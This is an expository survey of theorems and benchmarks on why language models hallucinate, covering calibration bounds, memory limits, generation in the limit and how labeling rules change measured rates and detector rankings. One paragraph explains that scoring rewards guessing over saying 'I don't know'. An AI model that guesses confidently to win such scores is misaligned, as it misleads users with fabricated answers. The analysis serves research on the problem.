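Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add prompts and abstention. They divide the plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and their theorem holds for any such division. Each prompt c has its own set of valid responses V_c, as in the acceptable-answer maps of Suzuki and colleagues. In the Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they say that working with an abstract set of errors lets them "side-step these definitional tangles".

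They prove their bound by using the language model as a classifier. In a test they call Is-It-Valid, half the items are valid outputs from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model classifies an item as valid if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the outputs it classifies as valid and the total probability the training distribution gives to those same outputs.

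Both kinds of misclassification lead to errors in the model's own output. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If it rejects valid outputs, the training distribution gives some probability to outputs at or below the threshold, and a calibrated model must give those outputs the same total probability. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

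Suppose the only prompt asks for the birthday of someone the model has no information about, and the training distribution always gives the right date. There are 364 wrong dates, and the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know". Here are two possible models:

| | Gives each date a probability of 1/365 | Always answers "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
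| δ | 0 | 1 |
| Lower bound on errors | 99.5% | Below zero |
| Actual error rate | 99.7% | 0% |

Both models reject the correct date, so they misclassify half the test. The second avoids errors by giving all its probability to a response that never occurs in the training distribution, which makes it badly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues therefore think hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage of training. As a counterexample to general inevitability, they describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that because models can abstain, hallucinations aren't inevitable.

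The claim about base models depends on the models being calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective leads to calibration, because whenever δ isn't zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted outputs would improve the objective. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This finding is only modest support, because GPT-4 is an old model and choosing among four options is much simpler than writing text.

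For facts without a pattern, they recover a bound like that of Kalai and Vempala. Suppose chance picks the right answer to each prompt independently. Let N be the number of training examples and sr (the singleton rate) the number of prompts answered exactly once in them, divided by N. Then, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

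*Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarizes its lower bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This slightly simplifies the formula, which for a calibrated model gives at least 18% with 100 million examples and only about 8% with one million.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that the trained model can't depend on answers it didn't see in training. We can therefore imagine picking those answers after training. The diagonal construction also picks answers after the model is fixed, but it picks them to make the model's outputs wrong. In this proof the answers are random, and a guess among 365 dates will usually be wrong by chance.

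A different bound applies when each prompt has exactly one valid response and abstention is an error. This bound has no calibration term, so it also covers models that have had further training. The paper's example is a trigram language model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time on average.

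The theorem covers any kind of error, including misspellings and bad grammar such as "She lost it and was completely out of his mind", which few people would call a hallucination. Whether the theorem is about hallucination therefore depends on what we put in E. Definition 4 has the same weakness, but here we can choose a better E.

Kalai and colleagues mention other things their definition leaves out. A biography with one false claim counts the same as one with twenty, and the seriousness of an error makes no difference. The definition also doesn't account for hedged answers, which matter if hallucination means confident error. Responses are evaluated only against the prompt. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones misses the point, but nothing in the prompt shows this.

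"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations survive later training because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a better expected score than abstaining. Developers could change this incentive by scoring models differently.

### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model truth as an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings. An adversary picks this language from a list of candidates, each with infinitely many strings. The adversary then shows the language's strings to a generator one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string of its own, which is a hallucination if it lies outside the language. They proved that some generator eventually outputs only valid strings it hasn't been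 shown, whichever language the adversary picks.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the work of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and of Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or suffer mode collapse, meaning that it fails to produce the full range of valid outputs.

In a simple case, the strings are whole numbers, positive and negative, and the candidate languages are "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". A generator that always outputs one more than the largest number it has been shown never hallucinates, but once it has been shown 0, it never outputs a negative number.

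Suppose we require breadth, so that from some point on the generator must be able to output every number in the target that it hasn't been shown, and no number outside the target. The adversary can defeat any generator as follows:

1. Show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's possible outputs are exactly the remaining numbers in "0 and up".
2. Show −1, then more positive numbers, until the possible outputs are exactly the remaining numbers in "−1 and up".
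3. Continue in the same way with −2, −3 and so on.

If the generator never achieves breadth for the language used at some step, the adversary stays with that language. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the target is the set of all whole numbers, and the generator's range was too narrow infinitely often.

Like the diagonal construction, this adversary reacts to the generator, but it can choose only among simple languages fixed in advance, so its truths are more natural than an arbitrary f. The obstacle is that no finite set of examples from "−5 and up" can rule out "all whole numbers".

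Breadth is a demanding requirement, though. A chatbot that could never state some obscure truths might still be very useful, and the theorem allows such a chatbot to avoid hallucinating. The model of truth also has no prompts, so a valid string can be irrelevant to what anyone wants to know.

### Random facts and limited memory

A model can also be wrong about facts in its training data if it lacks the memory to store them. Guo and Li (2026) isolate this cause in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They take a universe of plausible claims in which a small random subset is true and the rest are false. The training data includes every true claim, so no information is missing. The model gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 1, and it hallucinates when it gives a false claim a high score.

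One theorem states that, when facts are a tiny share of the universe, a model that accepts every fact and a share q of the falsehoods needs at least about log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. The general version replaces log₂(1/q) with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that the permitted error rates allow, which measures how different the model's scores for facts and falsehoods must be.

A counting argument explains the simple version. In a given memory state, the model accepts a fraction of about q of all claims. If n claims are chosen at random to be true, the model accepts all of them with probability about qⁿ. Each memory state therefore works for only a fraction of about qⁿ of the possible sets of n true claims. Covering all the sets requires at least about 1/qⁿ states, and so at least about n × log₂(1/q) bits of memory.

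With 10 bits per fact, for example, q is at least 1/1,024. If a million of 10¹² claims are facts, the model accepts nearly a billion falsehoods, or almost 1,000 for every fact.

Guo and Li show how a model short of memory can use it most efficiently under log loss, a standard training objective that heavily penalizes confident errors. The best solution gives all facts the same high score, gives some falsehoods that score too, and gives the other falsehoods zero. The model is therefore confident about some falsehoods instead of unsure, and no cutoff on the score can remove them without also removing the facts.

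In one experiment, small networks were trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones, and their scores separated true from false to within about 12% of the theoretical optimum. A larger pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, came within 14–22% of the optimum on random ID numbers and real ISBNs.

Guo and Li add that a model would need unlimited memory to eliminate these errors, unless it rejects every claim. This is true only if the number of possible claims grows without limit. In the example with 10¹² claims, storing the exact set of facts takes about 21 bits per fact, and a model with that much memory could be right about every claim.

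It is also unclear how often memory is the bottleneck in practice. Their small networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the birth dates of everyone alive, without their names, would take up about 6% of a trillion-parameter model. Guo and Li reply that training may devote only a small part of a model's memory to such facts, because language and reasoning also need memory and matter more to the training objective.

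### Forgetting and inference

Gengze Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, calculate how much a model can gain by forgetting. Let α be the share of facts it accepts, R its memory per fact, and h(α) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α. In the limit where facts are very rare, the share of falsehoods it accepts is at least

exp(−(R + h(α))/α),

with R and h(α) in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With 10 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact must accept at least 1 in 1,024 falsehoods. If it may forget half the facts, the bound drops to about 1 in 4 million. Rejecting every claim avoids hallucination altogether, as abstention does in the other models.

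If truth is purely random, no fact can be inferred from others. This is unrealistic in the opposite way from a truth function that a short program can compute. Gengze Xu and colleagues therefore also study a world with both random facts and rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother, so a claim can be true even if it never appeared in training.

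Learning the rules also uses memory. Suppose a model has 10 million bits for a million random facts. If the rules take up 2 million bits, 8 bits per fact remain, and a model that accepts every random fact must also accept at least 1 in 256 of the corresponding falsehoods, up from 1 in 1,024. In experiments with small networks, adding rules increased the number of accepted falsehoods at a given model size, and larger models did better. The experiments didn't measure the memory used for rules and facts separately, so they support the theory only in broad terms.

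Of the models of truth discussed here, this one seems closest to ordinary knowledge, which is also partly arbitrary and partly predictable. Its main simplification is treating the random facts as independent of the rules, whereas a real person's birthplace, for example, is partly predictable from where their parents lived.

### Confidence that the components don't support

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats factual truth as something outside the model and proves theorems about how a model's internal components combine their knowledge. An ideal answer would report that knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supply, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer the knowledge supports. Karpowicz proves, in an idealized setting, that no method of combination can meet all four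 conditions when the components compete over a fact they all contain.

In the paper's example, a model has information that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. Announcing a 15% cut in tariffs would be fabrication, and declining to answer would withhold the information the model has. The model could also describe the talks and add that it has no information about the outcome. This seems to be the best answer available, although Karpowicz objects that users may find it unsatisfying. The example is therefore weaker than the theorem it illustrates.

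A second theorem covers components that give probabilities. Suppose two components give 0.9 and 0.1 to the word that actually comes next, and the model averages these to 0.5. The components' average log loss is 1.20, but the log loss of the combined prediction is 0.69. Karpowicz counts the difference, 0.51, as excess confidence. If both components had given 0.5, the combined prediction would have been the same, but the difference would have been zero.

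This calculation doesn't depend on whether the next word makes the sentence true. Karpowicz acknowledges that an answer with excess confidence can be correct. He also acknowledges that in the theorem about transformers (the architecture of most language models), the size of the excess depends on how we divide the model into components. These theorems therefore don't show that a model must say anything false.

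### Missing information, memory and computability

The theorems compare as follows:

| Theorem | How truth is set | Several right answers? | Is abstaining an error? | What is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability theorem | Adversarially, against the model | No | Yes, unless f(s) is that string | Infinitely many errors in some formal world |
| Kalai and Vempala | At random | Yes | No, but it can reduce calibration | False factoids from calibrated models, if many facts appear once |
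| Kalai and colleagues | Any fixed division; at random for birthdays | Yes | No, but it can reduce calibration | Errors from calibrated models that can't tell valid outputs from errors |
| Generation in the limit | Adversarially, from a fixed list | Yes | Not an option | Invalid outputs or missing valid ones |
| Guo and Li; Gengze Xu and colleagues | At random, with rules in one version | Yes, many claims can be true | Rejecting a true claim counts as forgetting | Accepted falsehoods or forgotten facts, if memory is limited |
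| Karpowicz | Outside the model | Not specified | It can waste knowledge | Failure to meet all four ideals when components compete |

The inevitability theorem depends on computability. No program can list all the computable functions, but an enumeration learner that had such a list and unlimited computing power would eventually learn any computable ground-truth function, so the theorem would not apply to it.

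The same learner still wouldn't know a birthday missing from its training data, and it couldn't distinguish "−5 and up" from "all whole numbers" using finitely many examples. Both limits come from missing information. More data removes the first one, since the bound of Kalai and Vempala implies nothing if every fact appears at least twice. The limit found by Guo and Li applies to models that have already seen every fact, so those models need more memory or an external database rather than more data.

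Kalai and colleagues' bound can also apply when an answer is too hard to compute. Their example is asking a model to decrypt a message. The encrypted text may fully determine the answer, yet no practical program can find it. The model then can't tell the right decryption from wrong ones, just as it can't with birthdays. But "I don't know" is a valid response to both questions, so a model that is free to abstain doesn't have to get either wrong.

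## How the definition changes measured hallucination

Measuring hallucination requires a rule for deciding which outputs are wrong. For question answering, researchers usually have a model answer a dataset of questions and automatically compare each response with a short reference answer to label it. They then use the labels to test hallucination detectors, which are programs meant to detect wrong answers without access to the reference. The reference answer serves as f(s). Even when the reference is current and uncontested, the results depend on how closely a response has to match it.

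### One question under four rules

In October 2026, Jorma Valjakka and three colleagues compared two labeling instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference answer and c a claim in the response. The response counts as a hallucination

- under the reference instruction, if R ⊭ c for some c (the reference doesn't support the claim);
- under the factual instruction, if for some c, either R ⊨ not-c (the reference contradicts the claim) or c is a specific claim that is false.

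One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria, Australia. The addition is true, but the reference doesn't support it. GPT-5-mini labeled the response a hallucination under the reference instruction, although both human annotators had accepted it.

The table applies four rules to invented responses to this question. Exact match is the rule in Definition 4. Word overlap is a common automatic rule based on ROUGE-L, a score that depends on the longest sequence of words the response shares with the reference. If the reference is a single word and the response has n words including that one, the score is 2/(n + 1). Researchers often label a response that scores below 0.3 a hallucination.

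| Response | Exact match | Word overlap | Reference instruction | Factual instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | No | No | No | No |
| "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne" | Yes | Yes (0.29) | No | No |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | Yes | No (0.33) | Yes | No |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | Yes | No (0.33) | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney" | Yes | Yes (0) | Yes | Yes |
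| "I'm not sure" | Yes | Yes (0) | No | No |

("Yes" means that the rule labels the response a hallucination.)

Word overlap rejects a correct sentence because it has six words, but accepts a five-word response that makes a false claim about Queensland. Of the four rules, only the factual instruction matches ordinary usage in every row.

### How many labels change

Valjakka and colleagues used 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models answered each question, which gave 900 responses. An annotator labeled all of them by the factual criterion, searching the web when the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator labeled 300 of the responses and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them.

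GPT-5-mini then labeled the 900 responses under both instructions. Each instruction had a short version and a longer one with a decision tree, to check whether differences in the labels came from the criterion or the level of detail. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Labels | Accepted by the annotator but labeled hallucinations | Hallucinations missed | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
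| Human annotator | – | – | 44.6% |
| Reference instruction, short | 266 of 499 | 13 of 401 | 72.7% |
| Reference instruction, long | 317 of 499 | 15 of 401 | 78.1% |
| Factual instruction, short | 60 of 499 | 67 of 401 | 43.8% |
| Factual instruction, long | 56 of 499 | 60 of 401 | 44.1% |

Switching between the factual and reference criteria changed 29.6% of the labels with the short instructions and 34.2% with the long ones. Switching between the short and long instructions for the same criterion changed only 4.3% (factual) or 9.9% (reference). The human labels followed the factual criterion, so the factual instruction was bound to agree with them more, and that agreement doesn't make it better for every purpose. For a summary, which is judged against its source, the reference instruction would be closer to what people want.

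To test whether true additions caused the extra labels, Valjakka and colleagues took 138 responses that both annotators had accepted and cut each to its core answer, reducing the average length from 48 words to 16. Under the reference instruction, GPT-5-mini labeled 52.9% of the full responses as hallucinations but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Additions therefore explain more than half of these labels.

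The labels also depend on how a judge interprets the instruction. Under the short reference instruction, GPT-5.4 labeled 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 responses as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 163, close to the human annotator's 153, although the instruction was to use only the reference. The study doesn't explain the difference. Under the factual instruction, the two judges' results were much more similar.

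A few features of the study limit how far these numbers generalize. The responses came from old, small models, and a length limit cut off 258 of them mid-text. Most judges agreed less with the annotator on the truncated responses. Under the factual instruction, one small judge, Llama-3-8B, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's responses.

### How the ranking of detectors changes

Valjakka and colleagues compared labels and didn't test detectors with them. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, did test detectors, first with word-overlap labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether a response was correct in meaning. Here are the AUROC scores of six detectors on questions that people had typed into Google. (A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

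| Detector | What it measures | Llama: overlap | Llama: judge | Mistral: overlap | Mistral: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Effective number of dimensions in the model's internal states | **0.83** | 0.63 | **0.93** | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | Consistency of internal states across several answers | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across several answers | 0.78 | **0.74** | 0.84 | **0.73** |
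| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| LN-Entropy | Uncertainty across several answers, adjusted for length | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| LogDet | Spread of internal states for one answer | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

With overlap labels, eRank is the best detector for both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best for both, and eRank drops to fourth for Llama and second for Mistral. The responses and the detectors' scores are the same in both cases, so only the labels can explain the change. Some of the gaps are small and come from single runs, so the order in the middle of the table may not be reliable.

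Janiak and colleagues report the largest drop, for perplexity with Mistral, as 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.

The judge's labels are also imperfect. On 200 responses chosen to include many where the judge's labels conflicted with those from word overlap, the judge's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.14 for word overlap. The judge also counts refusals as hallucinations, so it would label "I'm not sure" a hallucination even though the factual instruction accepts that answer.

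Response length explains part of the problem. Long responses get low overlap scores even when they are correct, so a detector that reacts to length will seem to detect hallucinations. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) tested this by using length alone as a detector. Length did well against labels based on word overlap or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but came last against labels from a language-model judge. Janiak and colleagues found that eRank's score fell less when they changed the labels if they had shown Llama five examples of short answers. Its average score over three datasets fell from 0.77 to 0.64 without the examples, and from 0.71 to 0.68 with them.

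Janiak and colleagues also cite the inevitability theorem as showing that hallucinations are inevitable. But the theorem is about exact match with the ground-truth function. They define hallucination as fluent but factually incorrect output, and neither of their labeling rules uses exact match.

### Worlds with known answers

One way to avoid arguments about labels is to build a world in which a program knows everything. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, do this with three kinds of reference world, following their unified definition:

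- **Grid:** a small game world of rooms, keys, doors, fire and floods, with 839 questions. The game's state determines the answers.
- **Chess:** positions from real puzzles, played forward by random legal moves, with 350 questions. A chess engine computes the answers.
- **Terminal:** records of a software agent typing commands on a Linux computer, with 529 questions about files and commands.

Because the world is separate from what the model sees, researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. For example, they can post a notice that contradicts what the model has observed in a room. Under the conflict policy, observation overrides the notice. In chess, they can show the model the correct board along with a standard one-line code for the position, with two pieces swapped in the code. Adding the wrong code raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%.

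These are the overall error rates for some of the models, with chess scored without the code:

| Model | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. Models with reasoning also had up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, while the others had 256 tokens for the whole answer, so the table exaggerates the differences in underlying ability.

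Even when the truth is settled, the ranking of models depends on the world. Kimi made fewer errors than GPT-4o on the grid and in chess but more in the terminal. Error rates also depend on the kind of question. On the grid, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was in view and on 25.3% of questions about causes and effects, such as which squares a flood would reach. True information sometimes raised the error rate. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning was wrong 28.4% of the time with no notice displayed and 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice.

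HalluWorld comes closest here to a working ground-truth function. On the grid and in chess, a program calculates the right answer to every question, so nobody has to interpret a reference answer, and researchers can generate new questions that no model has memorized. The terminal labels are less certain. GPT-5.4 wrote those questions and answers from records of the computer's files, and also rated which questions were answerable. One question asks what a program would most likely have done if an earlier edit had been different. The listed answer is that it would have succeeded, but the records can't confirm this because the program was never run with that edit.

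HalluWorld excludes open-ended questions so that its labels can be certain. The grid answers are things like "yes", a number or a location, so a model cannot invent a court case or add a false detail to a true answer. Many of the errors are also not what people usually mean by hallucination. In one chess task, the model gets a list of 25 to 88 moves without a board and has to count how many of one side's pieces were captured. A wrong total looks more like a failed calculation than a fabrication. GPT-5.5's overall chess error rate was 48.3% without reasoning and 0.3% with it, which also suggests that most of the errors were failures to work out the answer.

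The benchmark also scores some answers differently from the definition it is based on. Some questions are about things the model hasn't seen, such as the contents of an unvisited room, and the right answer is "can't determine". A model that guesses "a red key" is marked wrong even if the room contains one, although the unified definition wouldn't count that guess as a hallucination. On questions that test whether a model recognizes the limits of its evidence, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.1% of the time on the grid and 23.1% of the time in the terminal, which is closer to real work.

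### Unverifiable and hedged statements

People who label free text have to make decisions that HalluWorld's short answers don't require. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages. Models wrote 18,400 of them, and people imitating models' mistakes wrote the other 1,600. Three annotators marked the hallucinated words in each answer, using the image as the standard.

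The annotators had to mark factual claims that they couldn't verify from the image. If a photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach, "This is a beach in Thailand" contains a hallucination, even if the photographer was in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Under the factual instruction of Valjakka and colleagues, the claim about Thailand would be a hallucination only if it were false. Under the unified definition, with the image as the reference world, the claim wouldn't be a hallucination because its truth value would be unknown.

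Hedged wording is harder to label. Mickus and colleagues write that expressions of uncertainty, such as "it looks like", are desirable and shouldn't be marked. But the guidelines for annotators exempt only the hedge itself, and annotators must still check whether the image supports the claim that follows. For "It looks like a beach in Thailand", an annotator following the guidelines would mark "Thailand", while someone who had read only the paper's summary might mark nothing. Liu and colleagues exclude claims of the form "X is likely true" from the unified definition unless they can be tested, as with "X is 70% likely".

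Even annotators who agree that an answer is wrong may count its errors differently. In one example, a model described a black sheep as grazing. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one marked the entire answer, another marked two passages and the third marked four, so a count of marked passages would range from one to four hallucinations. Agreement was highest for answers written by people and lowest for randomly chosen model outputs, which best represent what users see.

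### What a benchmark can show about the theorem

These measurements are good evidence that exact agreement with f is a poor definition of hallucination. The reference instruction is more lenient than Definition 4 because it allows paraphrases and admissions of ignorance. Even with this instruction, GPT-5-mini rejected more than half of the responses the annotator had accepted.

No benchmark score can confirm or refute the inevitability theorem, because a benchmark has finitely many questions and the theorem is about all computable ground-truth functions on infinitely many prompts. Even if a model answers every benchmark question correctly, we can define a ground-truth function f that matches the answer key on those questions and follows the diagonal construction on all other prompts. This f is computable because the finite answer key fits in a table, and every state of the model still errs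 on infinitely many prompts.

A score of zero wouldn't confirm the theorem either, since a program that stores the answer key would get every question right. On the grid and in chess, the program that computes HalluWorld's labels already makes no errors.
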